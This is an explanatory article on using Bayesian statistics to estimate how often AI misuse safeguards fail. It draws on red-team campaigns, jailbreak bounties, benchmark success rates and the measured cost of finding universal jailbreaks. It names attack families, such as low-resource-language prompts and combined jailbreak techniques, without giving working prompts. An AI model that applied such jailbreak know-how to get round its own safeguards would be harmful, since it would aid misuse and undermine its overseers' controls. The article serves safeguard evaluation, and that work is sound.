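# Estimating how well AI safeguards work from few incidents and red-team tests: Bayesian methods

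## What safeguard effectiveness is and what evidence there is of it

Safeguards against misuse are measures that AI developers take to stop people from using their models to cause harm, for example by getting help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. No safeguard works every time, so a company deciding whether to release a model wants to know how often its safeguards fail and how much work an attacker must do to make them fail. It usually has to judge this from a few weeks of testing and a handful of known failures. Bayesian statistics suits such problems because it expresses beliefs about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and gives a rule for revising that distribution when data arrive.

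Safeguard effectiveness has to be defined before it can be estimated, and the field has not agreed on a definition. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

### The usual safeguards

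The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests that would aid serious harm. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, screens each request and blocks those it scores as harmful. An output classifier does the same with the answer, often while the main model is still producing it. In offline monitoring, software and human reviewers search stored conversations for signs of misuse. Account bans shut out users who keep making suspicious requests. Developers patch a vulnerability after somebody has found it, typically by adding the successful attack to the training data of the model and its classifiers.

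Most developers combine several of these. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who uses nearly all of them, adds identity checks so that banned users cannot easily return, and retrains the models on newly found attacks every 24 hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists monitoring and incident response alongside safeguards that block requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, such as filtering its training data, as safeguards.

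An attempt that gets past all the safeguards and obtains what they exist to block is called a bypass. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a whole class of harmful requests. Developers pay or reward people, known as a red team, to look for bypasses so that they can be fixed. Red teams usually find some. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard a safeguard is to bypass than whether it can be bypassed, and there are at least three ways to measure this difficulty.

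### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a group of attackers makes N attempts over H hours and achieves X bypasses.

The bypass rate per attempt, which research papers mostly call the attack success rate, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. X/N estimates it. The bypass rate per attacker-hour is the expected number of bypasses in an hour of work, and X/H estimates it. The third measure is the time or money an attacker spends before the first bypass.

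If nothing changed during an attack, these three measures could be converted into one another. An attacker who makes r attempts an hour, each with probability p of success, would get rp bypasses an hour and wait 1/(rp) hours on average for the first. By the same logic, the expected cost per bypass equals the average budget spent on each request divided by the success rate, which is the formula in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over many turns of conversation. An attacker who spends $2 per request and succeeds 1% of the time pays an average of $200 per bypass. But attackers learn as they go, and someone who takes a week to find a universal jailbreak can use it again a minute later.

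In a hypothetical example of this problem, a red team spends 100 hours on each of two safeguards. Safeguard A has a good classifier but doesn't ban accounts, so attackers can make thousands of attempts. Safeguard B has a weaker classifier but bans accounts quickly, which slows all attackers down.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Bypasses | 20 | 5 |
| Bypass rate per attempt | 0.1% | 0.5% |
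| Bypasses per attacker-hour | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hours to first bypass | 40 | 10 |

A is five times better measured by bypasses per attempt, but four times worse measured by bypasses per hour. It is also better on time to the first bypass, because the team found nothing for 40 hours and then used one discovery twenty times. The best measure depends on the harm. Time to the first bypass matters most where a single useful answer could contribute to a catastrophe, while the hourly rate is a better guide for fraud or spam, where damage grows with volume.

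Real tests produce the same kind of disagreement. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report how red-teamers attacked a series of classifier systems that Anthropic built to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. A system with a single classifier had 2 such failures in 226,000 queries, and a cheaper two-stage system had 5 in 569,000. That is 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand queries, a dead heat. Yet the failures of the two-stage system took 33 hours each to find on average, less than those of the single classifier. If one counts only attacks that answered all eight questions, the advantage goes the other way: the single classifier had one, which took 100 hours to find, and the two-stage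 system had none within the bounty programme. (Experts working outside the programme did find some, with much effort and automated tools. The questions and the prize rules also changed between the two tests.)

The rate per attempt is the most widely used measure and the most criticized. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that it gives a bypass the same weight whether the attacker needed one query or the entire budget, and proposes a score that gives slow successes less weight. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) objects that the usual figures show how often attacks succeed but not how much effort they take, and measures that effort in computation. The computation needed to breach a given model varied up to about fivefold with the category of harm.

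### Attacker, scoring rule and date

All three numbers depend on more than the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack success rate estimates a probability that has a definite value only once someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue, and what conditions and resources they work with. Two rates that differ in any of these may estimate different probabilities.

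The scoring rule alone can change an attack's measured success rate from very high to very low. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching counted 96.0% of them as successful. When another AI model judged the same kind of attack by a stricter standard, the figure was 2.7%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attack methods. The number of attempts can matter a great deal because, if attempts were independent, a 1% chance of success per attempt would become a 63% chance of at least one success over a hundred attempts. A bypass can also be partial. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give the attacker, their scope and their ease of use, as Ferreira reported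 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

The attacker matters about as much. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a kit of 67 known jailbreak techniques and tried combinations of them on four leading models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares random combinations with ones guided by experts. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (6.3%) worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones (77%). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%.

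A safeguard's effectiveness depends on the date because safeguards and attacks both change. Testing with expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in the later Grok 4.5, though most other kinds of request became no safer. Safeguards can also become less effective after a model's release, as new methods of evasion appear and more people try them, which the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

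A complete statement of effectiveness is therefore rather long, because a much shorter one would leave out something the reader needs. For Grok 4.5, it would be that in mid-July 2026, a program assembled attacks at random from FAR.AI's kit, and 6.3% of those attacks obtained more than three quarters of the harmful answers they sought in at least one of five domains.

### Where the data come from

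These estimates use five kinds of evidence. The kinds differ in which events they count, whether anyone knows the exposure (the number of attempts or hours during which a bypass could have happened), and who chooses the attempts.

| Source | Events counted | Exposure | Who chooses the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Prompts that draw a prohibited answer | Known exactly | The designers, in advance |
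| Expert red team | Bypasses, or hours to a universal jailbreak | Known roughly, in hours | A few specialists who adapt as they go |
| Bug bounty | Reports that meet the prize rules | Queries known from logs, hours only estimated | Whoever signs up, with a prize in view |
| Automated attack | Successful attack variants, cost per success | Known, in queries and money | A program, within limits its makers set |
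| Incidents in use | Misuse that somebody detected and recorded | Mostly unknown | Real attackers |

Benchmarks are easy to run and repeat, so they cover more models than other kinds of evidence. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that, on 1,849 prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) broke the rules 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. Some benchmarks now include attack techniques as well as plain requests. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a new set of common adversarial techniques. The weakness of benchmarks is that their prompts are fixed, so developers can train against any that become public. The testing company Gray Swan keeps its prompts private for this reason. Its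 *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that each attempt on its biological misuse benchmark has a 2.9% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both measured in November 2026.

That 2.9% is more than five thousand times the lowest rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, but the gap does not show that Anthropic's safeguards are five thousand times better. The lower rate comes from a bounty, which counts every query a red-teamer sends, including idle probing, and this one scored a success only when one attack answered most of the eight questions.

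Expert red teams come closer to simulating a determined attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed 10 minutes to break one system's biological safeguards with a publicly known technique. For a system released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new technique. These results are informative, but they provide only one observation per system, from a small group of unusually skilled people.

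Bounties and contests bring in more people but give researchers less control. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic bounty that offered up to $15,000 per report. The researchers had to estimate the hours worked from usage logs, which they checked against a survey of participants. They estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the number of bypasses per hour would be uncertain by a factor of more than two even if the count of bypasses were exact. Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026 recorded its exposure directly. In that contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded in breaking a model. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the average rate describes few of them well.

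Automated attacks make it easy to estimate how much an attacker must spend to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend over $14,000 to find one. The tools don't include attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a better attacker might spend far less.

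Incidents are the only data on the people safeguards are meant to stop. Developers publish some of this data. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* lists enforcement and threat intelligence reports among the company's public documents. But nobody knows how many attackers tried, so an incident count doesn't give a success rate, and many bypasses are never counted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that even well-meaning people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them to companies, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it.

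### Bayes' rule

Turning such counts into an estimate requires a rule for how much a result should change an opinion. Suppose a developer assumes the safeguards are either strong, with a bypass rate of 0.2% per attempt, or weak, with a rate of 1%. Experience with similar systems suggests a one-in-five chance that they are weak. This probability, set before seeing the new data, is called the prior. Expressed as odds, it is 1 to 4, or 0.25.

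A red team now makes 300 independent attempts and achieves 2 bypasses. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to that result, and only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. Each bypass is five times as probable if the safeguards are weak (1% against 0.2%). Each of the 298 failed attempts is slightly less probable if they are weak (99% against 99.8%, a ratio of 0.992). Multiplying everything together gives

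likelihood ratio = 5² × 0.992²⁹⁸ ≈ 25 × 0.091 ≈ 2.3

Bayes' rule in its odds form then reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio ≈ 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 0.57

Odds of 0.57 correspond to a probability of 36%. This is the posterior, the developer's probability after seeing the data, up from 20% before. The two bypasses alone would have multiplied the odds by 25, but the many failed attempts offset most of that increase. An incident report that mentions only the bypasses leaves out this offsetting evidence.

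The bypass rate could be anything between 0 and 100%, so the prior is a curve over all those values. The same rule applies at each value, where the prior is multiplied by the likelihood, and the results are then rescaled to total one. If the developer starts by giving every rate equal weight and then observes 2 bypasses in 300 attempts, 95% of the posterior probability lies between about 0.2% and 2.4%. This range is called a 95% credible interval, and its upper end is about twelve times its lower end.

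### Why data are scarce for the gravest harms

The precision of an estimated bypass rate depends mainly on the number of bypasses. With k independent bypasses, the relative error is roughly 1/√k. Gray Swan's 157,308 breaks would give the average rate an error of a fraction of a percent if they were independent, but the real error is larger because people reuse attacks that work. In the oldest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, which leaves an error of about 28%. In the newest, they found one such vulnerability in 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts.

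Evidence is scarcest for the most dangerous requests, especially those about biological weapons, because developers give them the strongest safeguards, which makes bypasses rare and hard to find. Few people attempt attacks with such weapons, and nobody wants to wait for more attacks to get a better estimate. Tests also stop short of real harm. Anthropic's bounty used questions whose answers would not themselves be hazardous, and no red team will build a weapon to check that the instructions work. Developers also patch each bypass they find, so the count of bypasses describes an earlier version of the system.

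## What a test with no failures, or only one, shows

If a red team attacks a new safeguard 300 times and never gets through, the natural estimate of the bypass rate, X/N, is zero, which nobody should believe. The usual formula for error bars doesn't help, because it gives them zero width. Medical researchers have the same problem with rare side effects. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events* (1997) notes that the common approximations cannot handle a trial without any adverse events, and that researchers seldom report an interval in such cases. Bayes' rule handles a test with no bypasses the same way as any other test, and the algebra is short.

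### Counting attempts

Let p be the bypass rate per attempt. A convenient prior for p is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. With a = b = 1 it is flat. If the team makes n independent attempts and k of them succeed, the likelihood is proportional to pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. Its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out, one can read the prior as imaginary past data, in which a failures occurred in a + b trials.

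With a flat prior and 0 bypasses in 300 attempts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 301. Its mean is 1/302, or 0.33%. The probability that the true bypass rate exceeds u is (1 − u)³⁰¹, which falls to 5% at u = 0.99%. So the developer can be 95% sure that fewer than one attempt in a hundred gets through. A single bypass in the 300 attempts would double the mean to 0.66% and raise the 95% upper bound from 0.99% to 1.57%.

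A shortcut gives almost the same bound without a prior. If the true rate is p, a clean run of n attempts has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. If p is above about 3/n, then, a clean run has less than a 5% chance. For 300 clean attempts, this gives a bound of 1%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for samples above 30. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better for smaller samples. For five clean attempts, the rule of three gives 60% and the exact formula gives 45%.

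An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, doctors give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The bound is that high because the sample is small, and it is no reason to think the new agent is worse.

Using the bound as an estimate can also understate a danger. The Winkler paper describes how a co-author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. The posterior mean, which also drew on expert opinion about the test, puts it at about 5%, so the supposedly cautious number made the disorder look less likely. A developer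 who wants to know how many bypasses to expect in a million attempts should likewise use the posterior mean, because the bound is an upper limit on the rate rather than its expected value.

### Counting hours

The same calculation works for the bypass rate per attacker-hour, λ. If bypasses arrive at a constant rate, the probability of x of them in T hours is proportional to λˣ exp(−λT), the Poisson formula. The matching prior is the gamma distribution, with density proportional to λᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bλ). The posterior is also a gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b, so the prior is equivalent to b hours of testing in which the number of bypasses was a. A red team that logs the waiting time before each bypass can use the same update, adding the number of bypasses to a and the total waiting time to b. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*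 (2026) does this for industrial failures.

A developer usually cares less about λ than about whether the next S hours will be free of bypasses. For a known λ that probability is exp(−λS). Averaging it over the posterior gives

P(no bypass in the next S hours) = ((b + T)/(b + T + S))ᵃ⁺ˣ

because multiplying a gamma density by exp(−λS) simply adds S to its second parameter, and the fraction is what remains of the scaling constants. If the prior adds no hours (b = 0), this becomes T/(T + S) raised to the power of the posterior's shape parameter, a + x. With a flat prior on λ the shape parameter is 1 after a clean test and 2 after a test with one bypass.

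| Further hours | Chance of no bypass after 200 clean hours | After 200 hours with one bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 83% |
| 200 | 50% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 0.8% |

The 50% figure applies to a clean test of any length. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived it for safety-critical software. They showed that, without prior knowledge, a program that has run for T hours without failing has an even chance of running for another T. The result is nearly the same for attempts, since after 300 clean ones the chance that the next 300 are also clean is 301/601. Attackers worldwide may put in a total of 2,000 hours within days of a model's release. Even if they were no better than the red team, the chance of no bypass in those hours would be only 9% after a clean 200-hour test. The formula also assumes that λ stays constant,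 but attackers learn, which can raise it.

Littlewood and Strigini were worried about requirements such as those for airliners, which allow fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Someone who starts without prior beliefs and wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours. With any realistic amount of testing, the result therefore depends mostly on the choice of prior. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit to what testing can establish, though many readers had understood them that way. They write that faster computers had by then made much longer tests practical, but that this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for recognizing a failure could be trusted.

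### How far a clean test can move an opinion

A bound of 1% may be of little use to a developer trying to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Kaur works out when a test can distinguish such rates. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security vendor APIsec, defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget, and calculates it for benchmarks.

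Assume that a weak safeguard lets through 0.1% of harmful prompts and a strong one half as many. Each prompt that fails to get through multiplies the odds of "weak" by 0.999/0.9995, a factor barely below one. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. A perfect score on it gives

likelihood ratio = (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A developer who started with a 50% probability that the safeguard is weak would lower it to 44%. Scoring the same observations more cleverly cannot improve this estimate, because it adds no information about the safeguard.

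Halving the failure rate is a modest difference, but the result would not be much better if the alternative were a perfect safeguard. The weak safeguard would still have a 0.999⁵²⁰, or 0.59, chance of passing the test. The ratio would therefore be 0.59, and the probability that the safeguard is the weak one would fall from 50% to 37%.

If a weak safeguard fails at a small rate p and a strong one at p/2, a test of n prompts with no failures multiplies the odds that the safeguard is weak by about exp(−np/2). This formula uses the same approximation as the rule of three. To halve the odds, np/2 must be at least 0.693, so n must be at least 1.386/p. Kaur assumes that nobody can feasibly run more than 100,000 independent prompts. On that assumption, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

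The limit of 100,000 is a judgement. Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 recorded 5.7 million messages, although messages from the same person are far from independent. The formula does not depend on the limit, but changing the limit moves the boundary in proportion.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds that the safeguard is weak start at even, the test must divide those odds by at least 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts without a failure if a weak safeguard fails on 1% of prompts, and 92,097 if it fails on 0.01%.

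A failure on any given prompt is twice as probable under the weak hypothesis, but the other 519 prompts count slightly in favour of the strong one. The likelihood ratio for a single failure is therefore 2 × (0.999/0.9995)⁵¹⁹, or 1.54, which raises the probability of the weak hypothesis from 50% to 61%. Here one failure moves the odds further than a perfect score does, but at higher failure rates a perfect score moves them further. The two results carry equal weight when np/2 = 0.693 − np/2, which means p = 0.693/n. That is about 1.3 in 1,000 for 520 prompts and about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts.

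| Weak rate against strong rate | Odds of "weak" after 520 clean prompts, multiplied by | Odds after one failure in 520, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% against 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first two rows, a test with no failures and a test with one failure are both evidence that the safeguard works. Kaur's algebra is right, but the paper's summary can mislead because it describes the test with no failures as outweighing a single failure at high rates, which implies that the single failure is evidence against the safeguard. A weak safeguard with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure lowers the odds that the safeguard is weak to 0.15 of what they were. For 520 prompts, one failure counts against the safeguard only if the weak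 rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000.

A single reproducible failure is almost enough to establish that a model can be made to give a certain dangerous answer, but no number of prompts without a failure can establish as firmly that it can't.

### Why the attack success rate is the wrong guide

Kaur generalizes this argument to testing procedures whether or not they use fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that a procedure finds a bypass when the safeguards are weak, and q₀ the probability that it finds one when they are strong. If the procedure finds no bypass, the odds that the safeguards are weak are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

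If an expert team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a safeguard is weak by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If a second team breaks 90% of weak safeguards but also 85% of strong ones, five of its failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one by the first team. These illustrative figures show that a test's informativeness depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀, not on a high attack success rate alone.

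If the first team breaks a safeguard, the odds that it is weak go up ninefold, but if the second team does, they go up by only 6%. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, so its successes are almost no help in judging which system is better. The time its testers needed is much more informative.

To estimate q₁, a red team needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful output, to practise on. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur found that almost none report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system known to be safe enough. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the control will also make the red team look better at telling safe systems from unsafe ones than it is.

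An expert's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply. A second trial requires a different person who knows nothing of the first attempt. Expert campaigns are expensive, so the number of trials is usually tiny. If five campaigns have all failed, a flat prior gives a 14% chance that the sixth will succeed, with an upper bound of 39% on the success rate.

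### When 300 attempts are fewer than 300 trials

These calculations multiply probabilities as if attempts were independent, but in most collections of attacks they aren't. A red team could make 300 variants of one prompt by changing names, wording and punctuation. If the safeguard detects the idea behind the prompt, it will block nearly all of them. The team has then tested only one idea, so 3/300 is not a valid upper bound on the safeguard's failure rate.

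Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the attempts come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test uses 300 variants of one prompt and their results are perfectly correlated, the effective number of trials (n_eff) is 1. A more realistic test might use ten techniques with 30 variants each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a technique. The divisor is then 3.9, which leaves about 77 effective trials and raises the upper bound to 3.8%, from 1% for 300 independent trials.

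Kaur warns that putting n_eff into the binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and can be quite rough for clean tests. A fuller model gives each technique its own bypass rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same ten techniques and the same correlation, its upper bound is about 2.2%. Under both corrections, 1% is too optimistic. For either one, ρ can't be estimated from the test itself, because 300 identical results don't show which results are correlated. It has to come from earlier tests in which some attacks succeeded.

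Published results often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Treating prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response is more relevant because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

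More samples per prompt also help less than one might expect. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same questions many times gives a precise estimate of performance on the benchmark, but it only partly reduces the uncertainty about the wider population, because the choice of questions remains a source of error. Someone judging a safeguard nearly always wants to know about the wider population, since real attackers do not restrict themselves to the benchmark.

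### Stopping at the first bypass

Red teams often stop once they have broken the safeguard. If the first bypass comes on attempt 300, the likelihood is p(1 − p)²⁹⁹. If the team had planned exactly 300 attempts and one had succeeded, the likelihood would be 300 × p(1 − p)²⁹⁹, because the bypass could have come on any of the 300 attempts. The factor of 300 does not depend on p, so it cancels when the posterior is rescaled. Both plans therefore give the same posterior, with an upper bound of 1.57%.

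Frequentist intervals, which are designed to contain the true value in a set share of repeated tests, do depend on the plan, so two teams with identical logs can report different bounds. If a team planned exactly 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound is again 1.57%. If it planned to stop at the first bypass, the bound is 1.00%, because it is calculated from the probability that the first bypass takes at least 300 attempts.

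A 95% credible interval contains the true rate 95% of the time on average over rates drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for a particular low rate. If the team stops at the first bypass and uses a flat prior, the usual two-sided 95% interval contains a true rate well below 1% only about 78% of the time. Most of the misses happen when a lucky attack succeeds early and makes the safeguard look worse than it is. The simple ratio X/N does far worse. If the true rate were 1%, X/N would average 4.7% over many such tests.

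The opposite habit, stopping after a clean run, is more dangerous. A developer might patch the system after each bypass, restart the count, and release the model after 300 attempts in a row without a bypass. If the patches do nothing and the true rate stays at 1%, any given run of 300 attempts has a 5% chance of being clean. The developer will eventually get a clean run, after an average of about 1,900 attempts and 19 bypasses. Reporting only that run gives an upper bound of 1% and an estimate of a third of the true rate. The error comes from discarding the earlier attempts, not from the stopping rule. Those attempts would be irrelevant only if the patches had worked.

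Littlewood and Strigini consider the same problem in ordinary software. Most models of debugging assume that every fix succeeds, they write, but there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. The only direct way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Even good fixes bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often are removed first. In their example, from a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 71.

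### Which intervals to trust in small tests

The choice of interval matters a good deal when a test has fewer than a hundred items, as many safety tests do. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares interval methods by simulation for evalstats, a software package released in September 2026. The simulations used tests of 15 to 100 items with true pass rates from 2% to 98% and recorded how often each nominal 95% interval contained the true rate.

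| Method | Average coverage | With 15 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (the usual textbook formula) | 82.6% | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap (resampling the data) | 82.5% | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson (a corrected formula) | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Jeffreys (beta prior with a = b = ½) | 95.6% | 96.3% | 89.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) | 97.6% | 98.6% | 95.0% |

When no item fails, the first two methods wrongly show no uncertainty. The Wald interval has zero width, and so does the bootstrap interval, because every resample also has no failures. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

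The simulations don't cover bypass rates below 2%, and many of the rates that matter for the gravest harms are far lower. At those rates, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is still guaranteed by construction to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, provided the trials are independent. But for 0 bypasses in 100 attempts, it runs from 0 to 3.6%. That range includes both one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, so it gives a developer little help in judging which is closer to the true rate.

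Every method in the table also assumes that the scoring is correct, although another AI model often does it. Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the outputs and using their labels to correct the AI judge's errors. That works badly when a strong safeguard is tested and no bypasses are recorded, because a random sample of 15 or even 50 outputs will probably contain no bypass for the judge to have missed. The testers would need to give the judge some known bypasses and count how many it catches. If it catches half, 300 attempts with no recorded bypass provide only as much evidence as 150 perfectly scored ones, and the upper bound doubles to 2%.

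## How much the starting assumption decides

A red team that makes 300 attempts without a bypass has good evidence that the bypass rate is below about 1%. It has only weak evidence on whether the rate is 0.3% or 0.03%, so the choice between those depends mostly on the prior.

### Three ways to express ignorance

The flat prior, with a = b = 1, gives every bypass rate equal weight. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 100%. It is useful because the answer is the same whether one works with the rate or, say, the odds. A third option is a prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold range from one in a million up to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians use all three when they want to assume as little as possible, but with 300 attempts the three priors give quite different answers.

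| Prior | Prior chance that the rate is below 0.1% | Mean after no bypass | 95% upper bound | Mean after one bypass | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.66% | 1.57% |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 0.17% | 0.64% | 0.50% | 1.30% |
| Flat on a log scale | 50% | 0.04% | 0.23% | 0.33% | 0.99% |

After a test with no bypasses, the highest of the three estimates is 7.5 times the lowest. A single bypass doubles the estimate under the flat prior, triples it under the Jeffreys prior and multiplies it by 7.5 under the logarithmic prior. For any beta prior the factor is (a + 1)/a, where a is the number of imaginary failures in the prior, so the first real failure raises the estimate by a larger factor when a is smaller. The choice of prior hardly matters with plenty of data. For example, 30 bypasses in 3,000 attempts give a mean between 1.00% and 1.03% under all three.

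The flat prior assumes a 99% chance, before any test, that more than one attempt in a hundred gets through, so it is less neutral than it looks. Few people who have worked on a modern classifier believe that assumption. In draft guidance on clinical trials from January 2026, the FDA, the US drug regulator, says that no single type of prior for expressing ignorance is universally preferred. It adds that when data are thin, such a prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely and have a large effect on the estimate.

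### Asking experts

An analyst can replace the flat prior with one based on the judgment of people who know the safeguard. Suppose a security engineer says she is 80% sure that the bypass rate is below 1%. A beta prior with a = 1 matches her opinion when b = 160, so her opinion counts for as much as 159 clean attempts added to a flat prior. If she says 99% instead, b rises to 458. That change in her confidence has the same effect as 298 more clean attempts, about as many as in the whole red-team test.

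So it matters a good deal whether the things she is 99% sure of turn out true 99% of the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the best-known method for checking this, Cooke's Classical Model. Experts answer "seed questions" whose answers are known to the organizer but not to them. They score well on calibration if their intervals contain the truth as often as they said, and well on informativeness if the intervals are narrow. The two scores set each expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight.

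The method beat a simple average of the experts in 44 of 45 studies, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). But the researchers judged the results by the same product of calibration and informativeness that the method uses to set its weights, which may have favoured it. The method can also rely on only a few of the experts on a panel. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that nearly all the weight went to one or two of them.

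Researchers have begun to elicit estimates of AI misuse this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise. They do calibration exercises beforehand, and experienced forecasters question their reasoning. The results are still uneven. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that when cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers, one gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer however hard the tasks the AI could do. Good experts are also scarce, because they need to understand both the kind of harm and AI development. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) left open whether skilled general forecasters could make up for the shortage.

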